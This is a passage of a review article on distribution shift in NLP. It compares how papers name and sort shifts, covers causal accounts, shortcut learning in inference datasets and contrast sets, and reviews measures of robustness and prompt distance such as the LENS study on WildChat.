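Moreno-Torres and colleagues wrote their paper largely because researchers were using several names for the same idea and also applying the same name to different ideas. They found that even "covariate shift" had contradictory definitions. Several papers required p(y|x) to stay the same, while another defined the term by a change in p(y|x). They proposed a standard, but the confusion continued. Hupkes and colleagues cite them for the term "concept shift" and then call the same thing "label shift",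 a term many other researchers use for a change in p(y).

| Name | What changes | Who uses it this way |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability shift | How common each label is | Storkey; Moreno-Torres and colleagues; González and colleagues |
| Label shift | How common each label is | Several papers that González and colleagues list |
| Label shift | The right label for a given text | Hupkes and colleagues |
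| Label distribution shift | How common each label is | Li and colleagues |
| Concept shift | The right label for a given text | Moreno-Torres and colleagues, where the input determines the label |
| Concept shift | The texts within each class | Moreno-Torres and colleagues, where the label produces the input |
| Concept or semantic shift | The set of classes | Tamang and colleagues |

González and colleagues also list "target shift", "global drift", "class-prior change" and other names for a change in p(y). These synonyms make papers harder to find, but a name with two meanings can cause more harm. Suppose a developer reads that car reviews involve "label shift" in Hupkes and colleagues' sense, and applies a standard correction for label shift in the sense of a change in p(y). That correction assumes that p(x|y) has stayed the same and estimates the new class proportions from the texts.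 Since "unpredictable" still occurs in 40% of reviews, it would estimate that half of all reviews are still positive, when the true share is 26%.

The use of "concept shift" for new classes is harder to reconcile with the formulas. Tamang and colleagues formally define it as a change in p(y|x), but their main example is a classifier that has learned to recognise dogs and cats and is then shown a fox. If the training data contained no foxes, fox pictures had no label that could later change. The example could equally be described as an extreme label-proportion shift, because the share of foxes rose from zero. Calling it a label-set change avoids choosing between these two descriptions.

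### Three research lines as covariate shift

In *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues apply the scheme more broadly, treating research on adversarial attacks, new domains and dataset biases as studies of covariate shift. An adversarial attack alters a text to make a model fail, for example by changing "place" to "plcae". Li and colleagues regard the altered texts as coming from a new distribution close to the original one. Researchers studying domains compare texts from different sources, such as news and fiction, or from different groups of people. Those studying dataset biases test whether a model relies on shortcuts. For instance, two sentences that share most of their words are often paraphrases, so researchers scramble the words of a sentence to make pairs that share words but differ in meaning.

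One advantage of this approach is that it encourages researchers to test a method on all three kinds of data. Li and colleagues cite some studies in which methods designed for one kind also improved performance on another, and others in which they worsened it. A researcher who tests only on adversarial examples would miss both effects.

The drawback is that the term "covariate shift" then gives little information about a test. A typo, a change of genre and a failed shortcut all get the same name, though a spelling checker would help only with the typo. Li and colleagues also define covariate shift as a change in p(x), without requiring p(y|x) to stay the same. Attackers usually assume that their edits preserve the meaning and therefore the label, but a particular edit may not. The survey advises caution about breaking the assumptions of covariate shift.

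Dataset biases count as covariate shift only if x is the whole text. Someone who reads an entire car review can see that "unpredictable" is a criticism, and would label the review the same way before and after the shift. But for a classifier that looks only at that word, p(y|x) has fallen from 80% to 20%. The same test can therefore be a covariate shift for the people who label the reviews and a labelling-rule shift for a model that relies on the shortcut.

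## Sorting shifts by features and by causes

Covariate shift covers so many different changes that some researchers instead sort shifts by which features of the text changed, and others by the process that changed them.

### Background and semantic features

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* divides a text's features into semantic features, which help to predict the label, and background features, which don't. In sentiment classification, "best" and "beautifully" are semantic, while "movie" and "book" are background. Formally, the paper splits a representation of the text, φ(x), into a semantic part φₛ(x) and a background part φ_b(x). It assumes that the two parts are independent of each other and that

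p(φ_b(x) | y) = p(φ_b(x)), while p(φₛ(x) | y) ≠ p(φₛ(x))

Background features are equally common in every class, while semantic features are more common in some classes than in others. Moving from film reviews to book reviews is a background shift, because the subject changes but people praise books and films in much the same words. A semantic shift mainly changes the features that predict the label, as when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers, a class absent from its training data.

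The paper uses this split to predict which detectors will notice which shifts. A confidence detector flags a text if the classifier gives no label a high probability. It should miss background shifts, because features that are equally common in every class cancel out of the classifier's calculation:

p(y|x) ∝ p(φₛ(x) | y) p(y)

A classifier should therefore label a glowing book review "positive" as confidently as a glowing film review. A language-model detector instead flags a text if a language model trained on the original texts gives it a low probability. Any unusual wording can trigger this detector, including unusual background words.

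The experiments used two small models, RoBERTa for confidence and GPT-2 for probability, on 14 pairs of datasets. The table shows scores for six of the pairs, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Shift | Language-model detector | Confidence detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, sentences from film reviews | IMDb, long film reviews | Background | 97.9 | 66.2 |
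| IMDb | Yelp, reviews of businesses | Background | 77.9 | 67.1 |
| SNLI, inference from photo captions | MultiNLI, inference in several genres | Background | 96.7 | 75.6 |
| MultiNLI | RTE, inference from another source | Background | 68.0 | 76.5 |
| News, five most common topics | News, 36 other topics | Semantic | 60.2 | 78.9 |
| Wikipedia, four classes | Wikipedia, ten other classes | Semantic | 75.4 | 88.8 |

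The language-model detector did better on 11 of the 12 background shifts, and the confidence detector did better on both semantic shifts. Two semantic pairs are a small sample, and the pattern may also depend on model size, because a larger RoBERTa model closed the gap on the one background pair where the paper tried it. But the distinction has been useful for other detectors too. The detector in *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues, 2023) measures how smoothly a text's internal representation changes from one layer of a model to the next, and it also catches background shifts better than semantic ones.

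The predictions fail on some tests that researchers built to expose weaknesses. One such test makes contradictions by replacing a word in a sentence with its opposite. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* counts this as a semantic shift, but the confidence detector scored only 55.3. The language-model detector scored 4.5, far worse than guessing. The two sentences in each pair are nearly identical, and language models give repetitive text a high probability, so the detector rated the new examples as especially familiar.

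The definitions also handle shortcuts poorly. Negation correlates with contradiction in MultiNLI, so "not" counts as a semantic feature of that dataset, just as "beautifully" counts as a semantic feature of film reviews. Yet a developer can expect "beautifully" to remain a sign of praise in book reviews, and has much less reason to expect "not" to remain a sign of contradiction in sentence pairs from other sources. To tell these cases apart, we need to know why the word and the label are correlated.

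### Which came first, the text or the label

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) separates causal learning, which predicts an effect from its cause, from anticausal learning, which predicts a cause from its effect. Part-of-speech tagging is causal, because the sentence exists first and a linguist then tags it. Predicting a customer's own star rating from their review is anticausal, because the customer's opinion produced the text.

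Moreno-Torres and colleagues had built the same distinction into their definitions, and Schölkopf and colleagues give a reason for it. They assume that the mechanism by which causes produce effects doesn't depend on how common each cause is. A linguist applies the same tagging rules to news and novels, so p(x) can change while p(y|x) stays the same, which is covariate shift. For the star ratings, the mechanism is p(x|y), the way happy and unhappy customers write. A faulty batch makes more customers unhappy but doesn't change how each group writes, so that was a label-proportion shift. Knowing whether the text or the label came first can therefore help a developer choose between the two types.

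Causal direction depends on how the data were collected, not on the task. Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, point out that the annotators for SQuAD started from a passage and wrote questions about it, so answering those questions is anticausal. In Natural Questions, people typed queries into a search engine and annotators then looked for answers, so answering is causal. Translation data usually mix both directions, because some pairs began as English sentences and others as Spanish ones.

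Jin and colleagues tested whether the independence assumption holds for language. If the cause and the mechanism share no information, describing them separately should waste no space, whereas describing the effect and then the cause may repeat some information. They compressed six sets of translations both ways. In five, starting from the original sentences took less space. For English sentences translated into Spanish, starting from the originals took 2,080 kilobits and starting from the translations took 2,427. French sentences translated into English were the exception.

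The assumption also predicts that extra unlabelled texts should help only if the task is anticausal. They reveal more about p(x), which should contain information about p(y|x) only in that case. Adapting a model to a new domain should work better if the task is causal, because p(y|x) is then more likely to stay the same there. Jin and colleagues collected published results on both methods.

| Method | Mean gain, causal tasks | Mean gain, anticausal tasks |
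|---|---|---|
| Adding unlabelled texts | 0.04 (55 results) | 1.70 (50 results) |
| Adapting to a new domain | 5.18 (22 results) | 1.26 (11 results) |

Both differences are statistically significant and in the predicted direction. However, the causal results come largely from different tasks than the anticausal ones, such as parsing rather than sentiment classification, and these tasks differ in many other ways. The prediction about adaptation is also less secure than it looks, because the gains are measured against a model with no adaptation. If p(y|x) does carry over, that model should already do fairly well, leaving less room for improvement.

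Jin and colleagues used a simple cipher to avoid the problem of comparing different tasks. They replaced each letter of some English text with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, then added noise to one version so that it would count as the effect. On BLEU, a 100-point scale of translation quality, extra unlabelled text added 2 to 4 points in the causal direction and 38 in the anticausal direction. The setup probably exaggerated the difference, because the models were trained on the unlabelled text by removing noise from it, which is much of what the anticausal task required.

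Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, provide better evidence that the direction matters in practice. They let Z be something that should not affect the answer, such as a film's genre when a model predicts its star rating. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if its prediction would have been the same had Z been different, with everything else left alone:

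f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

Nobody can observe the review that the same person would have written if the film had belonged to another genre. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive conditions that an invariant model must meet on ordinary data, which depend on the causal direction. If the label produced the text, predictions must be independent of Z among texts with the same label. If the text produced the label, and a hidden common cause links Z to the label, predictions must be independent of Z overall.

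MultiNLI shows why the two conditions are different. Its annotators received a premise and a label, then wrote a hypothesis to fit the label. Contradictions contain more negation, so even a perfect model would predict "contradiction" more often when the hypothesis contains "not". Requiring equal predictions for all pairs with and without "not" would force that model to make mistakes. Comparing only pairs with the same correct label avoids this problem and still penalises a model that uses "not" as a shortcut.

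Veitch and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, with a penalty for violating one condition or the other. On MultiNLI, the penalty that matched the causal direction greatly improved accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and negation, with little loss of overall accuracy. The mismatched penalty did no better than ordinary training. In another anticausal task, BERT had to work out from an Amazon review whether the product was clothing. The mismatched penalty made its answers more sensitive to irrelevant praise or criticism than they were with no penalty. Even when developers get the direction right, they must know in advance which feature to put in Z.

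### Causes that the model can't observe

Lin and colleagues deal with shifts whose causes nobody has identified. Some causes lie outside the text, such as the age of the person who wrote or labelled it. Others are visible in the text to a human reader but missing from the model's representation, the list of numbers it converts the text into.

Suppose a developer has labelled texts from a source distribution P and unlabelled texts from a target distribution Q, and wants to know the model's average loss L on Q. The usual estimate starts by giving each source text a weight α, which is how many times as common such texts are in Q as in P. The developer also trains a second model, g, to predict the first model's loss ℓ on each text. The two go together as follows:

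L = E_P[α(ℓ − g)] + E_Q[g]

The last term is the predicted average loss on the new texts. The other term uses the labelled texts to correct errors in that prediction. Statisticians call this estimate "doubly robust" because it is right if either α or g is right.

To get α and g right, however, the developer may need variables that the representation leaves out. Call the estimate without them L_short. Lin and colleagues adapt a result from causal inference to limit how far off it can be:

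|L_short − L| ≤ ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν

The developer can estimate σ and ν from the data. σ is the typical error of g. ν equals 1 if P and Q look identical and grows as the weights become more uneven. The other three terms describe the omitted variables. C_Y is how much including them would improve the prediction of the loss, C_D is how much including them would change the weights, and ρ is how strongly those two effects are correlated. If customers on a new website are younger but age has no effect on the model's loss, C_Y is zero and leaving age out does no harm.

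Adding the limit to the estimate gives the worst-case loss:

L_worst = L_short + ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν

For example, suppose L_short is 0.40, σ is 0.5 and ν is 1.2. If the developer assumes that ρ · C_Y · C_D is 0.1, the worst-case loss is 0.46, but if it is 0.5, the worst-case loss is 0.70. The developer can't tell from the data which value is right. Lin and colleagues suggest hiding some known features and measuring how much difference that makes, which gives a plausible size for the effect of the unknown ones.

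The method assumes covariate shift only after the omitted variables are added to the input. Similarly, putting "film" or "car" at the start of each review gives "unpredictable" a stable meaning. If the developer doesn't know which reviews are about cars, what looks like a change in the labelling rule is a covariate shift with a missing variable.

The first experiments measured the performance of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on MATH-Perturb, a set of altered problems from high-school mathematics competitions. Some alterations change only surface details such as the numbers, while others change the logic of the solution. The doubly robust estimate overstated performance on both kinds of problem, particularly those with new logic. As Lin and colleagues raised the assumed strength of the omitted variables, the worst-case figure fell until it matched the true performance. A large enough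 assumed strength was bound to produce a match, so the strength required is more informative, and it was much greater for the problems with new logic. A representation probably captures changed numbers more easily than a changed line of reasoning.

Lin and colleagues also trained simple linear models to minimise the worst-case loss. They took Amazon reviews, computed an artificial label from ten known features and hid a random selection of those features from the model. Over 100 runs, the method's advantage over doubly robust training grew with the strength of the hidden features. The method also helped on two sets of real labels, but the best assumed strength differed between tasks. It was about 0.8 for predicting how positive a sentence seems to readers and about 0.06 for detecting hate speech. Assuming too high a strength eventually made performance worse. The researchers found the best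 values using labels from the target data, which a developer would not normally have.

### Are shortcuts a fault of the data or the model?

The causal view helps explain where shortcuts come from, but researchers disagree about whether the problem is the data that contain them or the models that use them.

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gave early evidence of flaws in the data. The researchers trained a simple word-based classifier on hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI correctly, although without the premises it should have done little better than guessing. Always choosing the most common label would have been right about 35% of the time.

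The annotators' habits had left clues to the labels in the hypotheses. The premises in SNLI are photo captions, and "sleeping" contradicts almost any activity in a photo, so annotators often used it to write contradictions. The instructions may have encouraged other habits. They gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of entailment, and both "animal" and "outdoors" became signs of entailment. Gururangan and colleagues stress that this doesn't make any individual example wrong, and call artefacts "a problem with the sample distribution". In their tests, the best of three inference models scored 93.4% on the SNLI examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest, though the rest may be harder for other reasons too.

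Replacing the annotators with language models doesn't solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on examples written by language models. Classifiers trained on one language model's examples did much better on examples from other language models than on SNLI, which suggests that the models produce similar patterns.

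*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, the test set that Yang and colleagues filed under several headings. HANS targets three related shortcuts. The broadest is to assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but does not entail it. HANS has 30,000 premise-hypothesis pairs, generated from templates, and the shortcuts give the right answer for only half of them.

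Four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, were nearly always right on sentence pairs where the shortcut gave the right answer. On pairs where it gave the wrong answer, they were right less than 10% of the time in most cases, although guessing would have scored 50%. People recruited online scored 77% on these pairs, so the task was not impossibly hard.

McCoy and colleagues found evidence for both sides of the dispute. In MultiNLI, 2,158 examples support the word-overlap shortcut and only 261 contradict it. When they added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, an increase of about 8%, most of the models did very well on HANS. The learning methods had not changed, so the original data must have been part of the cause. But SPINN, a model that receives the grammatical structure of each sentence, did markedly better than two others on some of the shortcuts after training on the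 same original data. MultiNLI therefore contained some evidence against the shortcuts that the other models failed to use.

One result could support either side. BERT scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object of the premise, even though other research had shown that it could distinguish subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues conclude that MultiNLI did not show how to use that information for inference. But it is equally possible that BERT did not use the information because a simpler rule already worked for most examples.

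The data contained the shortcut and the learning method favored it, so changing either can help. *HypoNLI* (2020) tries both, by removing some of the training examples and by training the model against the shortcut. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2019) leaves the data unchanged and trains the model so that a classifier can't recover the label from its representation of the hypothesis. Removing examples can create a new shortcut. Gururangan and colleagues warn that if developers delete every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a sign of the other two labels.

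Ordinary test scores are also a poor guide to whether such remedies work. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes a method that gives less weight to training examples with strong artefacts. The method added only 0.2 percentage points to the score on SNLI, but the same artefacts help models answer SNLI's test examples, so a model that stops relying on them has little to gain there.

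Contrast sets are a more direct test. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), experts made small edits to existing test examples, usually to change the right answer. In one negative film review, for instance, they changed "the premise is promising" to "the premise is perfect" and made similar edits that turned the review positive. Most of the wording stays the same, including any incidental words that a model might rely on. The experts did this for ten datasets, including these four.

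| Dataset | Original score | Score on edited examples | Sets with every version right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, sentiment | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP, questions that need arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| MC-TACO, common sense about time | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

The researchers also tested themselves on four of the ten datasets. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, usually much less than the models' scores, so the edits had not simply made the examples harder. Gardner and colleagues caution that a contrast set can show that a model has failed to learn a task but can't prove that it has succeeded, because nobody can write every possible edit.

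All of these HANS and contrast-set scores come from models of 2020 or earlier, so they don't show what current models can do. In 2025, MATH-Perturb applied a similar idea to newer models and, according to Lin and colleagues, found that they did significantly worse on the altered problems than on the originals. Those models are now out of date too. A high score on HANS today would be hard to interpret because the test has been public since 2019 and a model may have seen it in pretraining.

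### Can developers observe features and causes?

The main objection to sorting shifts in these ways is that texts aren't labeled with their background features, and datasets rarely come with a list of causes. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* counts the move from MultiNLI to RTE as a background shift, for example, even though the number of labels also falls from three to two. This was the only background shift on which the confidence detector performed best. The assumption that background and semantic features are independent is also doubtful, since the topic of a review can determine whether "unpredictable" is praise.

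Hidden causes also complicate the causal view. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) considers an unobserved factor that differs between two data sources. If the factor affects the text only through the label, p(x|y) stays the same. If it affects the label only through the text, p(y|x) stays the same. If it affects both directly, both distributions can change. For example, a new website might attract younger customers, who use different slang and like different products.

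In a simulation of this kind, an ordinary regression learned the reverse of the true relationship, as did invariant risk minimisation and group DRO, two training methods designed to handle differences between sources. The real data Reddy and colleagues studied were tables rather than texts, so it is unclear how often this happens in language tasks.

Defenders of these schemes can reply that developers don't need to observe everything. Whoever builds a dataset knows whether the text or the label came first, and Jin and colleagues recommend recording it. Researchers can use a rough substitute for a feature that is hard to measure, as Veitch and colleagues do when they use star ratings in place of sentiment. People who write contrast sets change the feature themselves, so they don't have to find it in existing data. And developers can use the bound from Lin and colleagues by guessing how strong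 the omitted variables are, without naming them.

This reply is convincing for datasets built for a particular task. It is weaker for text that developers gather from the web, where they may not know who wrote it or why, or what to record about it.

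## Measuring a shift instead of naming its type

A developer who can't identify the features or causes behind a shift can still count a model's mistakes on the new data. Some researchers therefore measure how far the new data are from the old and how much worse the model does on the new data, without classifying the shift. These measurements may be more useful than the type of shift for deciding whether to retrain a model.

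Ideally, the distance would predict the loss, because a developer can calculate the distance between two sets of texts without labelling anything. Theory provides only a weak link. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, describe the usual guarantee for a model f that learned from distribution D and now faces distribution D′:

|acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ d(D, D′)

A model's accuracy on the old data and its accuracy on the new data can differ by at most d, a distance between the two distributions. But if d is 0.3, a model that is 90% accurate on the old data could be anywhere from 60% to 100% accurate on the new data. Because this range is so wide, researchers have looked for patterns in how real models behave.

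### Effective robustness

Suppose one model scores 80% on the old data and 75% on the new, while another scores 90% and 76%. The 90% model is slightly better on the new data, but it lost 14 points and the other lost only 5. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, use this pair to argue that researchers should separate robustness from general accuracy. They test many ordinary models on both datasets and fit a line, β, that predicts a model's new score from its old one. Effective robustness is the difference between the actual score and the prediction:

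ρ(f) = acc_new(f) − β(acc_old(f))

Suppose ordinary models that score 80% on the old data typically score 64% on the new data, and those that score 90% typically score 78%. A model that scores 80% on the old data and 75% on the new data is 11 points above the typical score, so its effective robustness is +11 points. A model that scores 90% on the old data and 76% on the new data has an effective robustness of −2 points.

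A developer choosing between these two should still prefer the 90% model, which makes fewer mistakes on both datasets. Effective robustness can rise even when a model gets worse. If a new training method cut the 90% model's scores to 70% on the original data and 60% on the new data, the line would predict 50% on the new data, so its effective robustness would rise to +10. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in the model's score on the new data, which would be −16 here.

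The measure is useful only if ordinary models fall close to a line, and they often do. *Accuracy on the Line* tested more than 3,000 image models and found that, on most shifts, they lay almost exactly on one line, regardless of their design or how much data they were trained on. The fit is best on a probit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. One exception was a shift between hospitals, where models that were 95% accurate on tissue images from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% on images from a new one.

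### From Wikipedia to product reviews

The pattern had already appeared in language tasks. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) introduced four new test sets for SQuAD. One used other Wikipedia articles from the same period as the originals, and the other three used *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. The researchers matched the passage lengths and had crowdworkers write questions with the original interface and instructions. The test sets therefore differed mainly in the source of their text, whereas existing question-answering datasets also differ in who wrote the questions and how.

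They ran over 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard on the new sets and answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves. The scores are F1, which measures the word overlap between an answer and a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

| New test set | Questions | Average drop, models | Average drop, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 7,938 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| *New York Times* | 10,065 | 3.8 | 0.1 |
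| Reddit | 9,803 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 9,885 | 17.4 | 3.0 |

The small drop on Wikipedia suggests that years of leaderboard competition had not simply fitted the models to the old test questions. Human scores show that the Amazon questions were not much harder in themselves.

Individual models lost very different amounts on the Amazon set.

| Model | SQuAD | Amazon | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllenNLP BiDAF | 77.2 | 56.2 | 21.0 |
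| BiDAF with ELMo | 85.9 | 69.2 | 16.7 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 80.8 | 11.9 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 85.7 | 9.2 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 81.7 | 13.4 |
| People | 95.1 | 92.1 | 3.0 |

The distance between the texts was the same for every model in this table, but the drops range from 9.2 to 21.0 points. Such a distance therefore can't determine the loss without some information about the model. The SQuAD score gives much of that information, since a straight line fitted to it explains 89% of the variation in Amazon scores. It doesn't give all of it, because the two XLNet models had almost the same SQuAD score but differed by four points on Amazon.

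Miller and colleagues could not explain why performance dropped so much more on the Reddit and Amazon sets than on the *New York Times* set. They compared the sets by answer type, sentence structure and the reasoning required, but none of these explained more than a small part of the drops. They suggested that other researchers look for a measure of the difference between datasets that would explain them.

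### What happened to the line

Those models are now long out of date, but later work has tested the pattern on newer ones. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) compared over 350 models on SQuAD and 15 other datasets. Most models fine-tuned on SQuAD followed one trend, including those trained with methods designed to improve robustness. Models that received only a prompt, with or without a few worked examples, were clearly above that trend.

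This doesn't necessarily make prompting the better choice. The best fine-tuned model did about as well on the other datasets as the best model prompted with examples, and over 10 points better on SQuAD. There is also no reason to expect a model that has never trained on SQuAD to do better there than elsewhere, so a small gap is less impressive. Consistent with this, Awadalla and colleagues found that the effective robustness of GPT-type models fell as the number of SQuAD training examples rose from 16 to 1,024.

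Other researchers use the line to estimate accuracy on new data without labeling it. They take several models and count how often each pair gives the same answer, first on the old data and then on the new. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that agreement between neural networks often follows the same line as accuracy. When it does, a developer can fit the line to agreement and use it to convert a model's accuracy on the old data into an estimate of its accuracy on the new.

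*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) extends the method to fine-tuned language models. Copies of one pretrained model tend to make the same mistakes, so they agree too often. Starting each copy with a different random output layer made them disagree enough for the method to work. The estimates had an average error of 3.5% on the Reddit questions and 6.3% on the Amazon ones, compared with about 10% on both when the copies differed only in the order of their training data.

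The method is least reliable when models share a shortcut, because they can then agree on wrong answers. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that spurious correlations turn the line into a curve and raise agreement above accuracy. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that noisy labels can also break the pattern.

Effective robustness also seems unlikely to be a general property of a model. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2 models on one inference dataset and tested them on seven others at many points during training. For each test set, they calculated how far the model scored above or below what its in-distribution accuracy predicted, then checked whether these differences rose and fell together. Some pairs of test sets had a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another. Neither larger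 models nor a different training set made the pattern more consistent. A developer who measures effective robustness on one new dataset therefore can't assume it will carry over to another.

### Measuring the distance between prompts

In April 2026, Seegmiller and Preum presented LENS, a framework that measures both the distance and the loss for chatbot prompts. The prompts come from WildChat, which Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, collected by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their conversations. Seegmiller and Preum used the first prompt and answer from 479,000 English conversations and divided them in three ways:

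- Time: They cut the collection into 12 equal parts by date, which they call months, and tested models trained on earlier prompts on those from a later month. This gave 64 settings.
- User group: They grouped people by when they first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day. Eight groups had enough data, which gave 56 settings.
- Place: They compared nine cities and regions, including Tokyo, Paris and California, which gave 72 settings.

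In each of the 192 settings, they fine-tuned two copies of the same base model, one on prompts and answers from the old source and the other, which they call the oracle, on those from the target source. Both copies answered 100 new prompts from the target source, and OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the better answer or declared a tie. The loss rate is the share of these comparisons that the old-source model lost. Across three base models (two sizes of Qwen2.5 and one of Llama 3), they trained 81 models on the 27 old sources and made 57,600 comparisons.

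Their main measure of distance was MAUVE, which Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues designed to compare machine-written text with human text (*MAUVE*, 2021). It converts each text into a vector, groups similar vectors into clusters, and calculates the share of each collection in each cluster. It then compares each collection with mixtures of the two.

Suppose there are two clusters, homework questions and stories. The old prompts are 80% homework and 20% stories, and the new prompts are the reverse. An equal mixture is half homework and half stories. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, is the same for both collections:

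0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19

MAUVE multiplies this by a constant c and calculates exp(−0.19c) for each collection, which gives one point on a graph. Other mixtures give other points, and the score is the area under the resulting curve. It is 1 if the collections are identical and close to 0 if they have little in common. The score also depends on c. In this example, both coordinates of the point are 0.82 if c is 1 and 0.38 if c is 5. A score of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that half the prompts are alike, and scores are comparable only if researchers calculate them in the same way.

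The choice of vectors also affects the results. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) reports poor results with some simple representations of text. *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) argues that MAUVE works because of its clustering, and that older divergence measures may do better on the same clusters.

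LENS includes three other measures. The Δ-score is the probability that a random new prompt is at least as typical of the training prompts as a random training prompt, so 0.5 means no shift. BLEU measures how many short word sequences the two sets of prompts share. Perplexity measures how poorly a model trained on the training prompts predicts the new ones.

| | Time | User group | Place | Random splits |
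|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAUVE (lower means more shift) | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| Δ-score (lower means more shift) | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| BLEU (lower means more shift) | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Loss rate against the oracle | 44% | 87% | 88% | Not tested |
| Win rate against the oracle | 37% | 2% | 1% | Not tested |
| Ties | 16% | 9% | 9% | Not tested |

Perplexity hardly distinguished the shifted prompts from random splits. Seegmiller and Preum suspect that the base models were pretrained on so much text that few prompts had high perplexity.

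### Does a larger distance mean a larger loss?

The average loss rate over all settings was 73%, which is the share of comparisons lost, not the size of a fall in performance. Two equally good models that tied 16% of the time would each lose about 42% of their comparisons, so the 44% loss rate for time is close to even. The results for user groups and places are much more lopsided.

User groups had the smallest shift by MAUVE, the Δ-score and BLEU, yet their loss was almost as large as the loss for places and about twice as large as the loss for time. Shifts with the same score can also have very different losses. The average MAUVE score for time was 0.54, with a loss rate of 44%. A model trained on prompts from Tokyo and tested on prompts from California also had a score of 0.54, but its loss rate was 77%.

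One reason is that the oracles are not equivalent. In the time settings, the oracle trained on every month through the target month. If the old model trained on months 0 to 3 and the target was month 7, about half of the oracle's training data came from the same months as the old model's. For user groups and places, all of the oracle's data came from the target. This difference made the time comparison milder, so the loss rates don't show that time matters less than place.

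Distance is a better guide within one kind of shift than across kinds. Both the MAUVE distance and the loss rate grew with the number of months between training and testing. For a place, 77% was a relatively good result. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) gives a similar result for programs that detect AI-written text. The harder it was to tell two language models' writing apart, the better a detector trained on one model's writing worked on the other's, with a correlation of 0.755. But in BOSS, the benchmark by Yuan and colleagues, the model did far worse on the dataset closer to the training reviews. A developer can use distance as a warning sign when comparing this month's prompts with last month's, but not to decide whether a new country or a new group of users poses the greater risk.

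### Did only the prompts change?

Seegmiller and Preum describe prompt shift as a kind of covariate shift, which implies that the right answer to a given prompt stays the same. In WildChat, however, the answers came from six versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Zhao and colleagues report that they suspended the GPT-4 service from July to October 2023 to save money, and that from January 2024 it handled more conversations than GPT-3.5. The same prompt could therefore have a different target answer in 2024 than in 2023.

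This could explain the whole result for time, because the oracle always had later data than its opponent, and later answers often came from a stronger model. Slightly better training answers might produce a narrow lead of about 44% to 37% even if the prompts had not changed.

Better answers can't explain the losses between user groups, though. Each group served as both the old source and the target. If late adopters had better answers in their training data, the model trained on them should have beaten the other groups' oracles. But no group's model did well on the other groups. Win rates averaged 2%, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point.

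Repetition by individual users is a more likely explanation. Seegmiller and Preum sampled training and test prompts from the same groups and places, apparently without separating them by person. They removed exact duplicates, but they note that heavy users often sent variations on a template. Both of their published examples of typical Pennsylvania prompts are requests for scripts about college sports. An oracle may therefore have trained on near copies of its test prompts, written by the same people. That would help a chatbot with regular customers, but it would be little evidence of how Pennsylvania differs from Paris. Splitting the training and test data by user would test this explanation.

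Relying on a single AI judge adds further uncertainty. Seegmiller and Preum instructed GPT-4o to ignore the length and order of the answers, but they report no comparison with human judges and acknowledge that AI judges have known limitations. A preference for one style of answer could easily explain the narrow margin over time. It is less likely to explain the losses between groups, because a favoured style should have helped the same model against every opponent.

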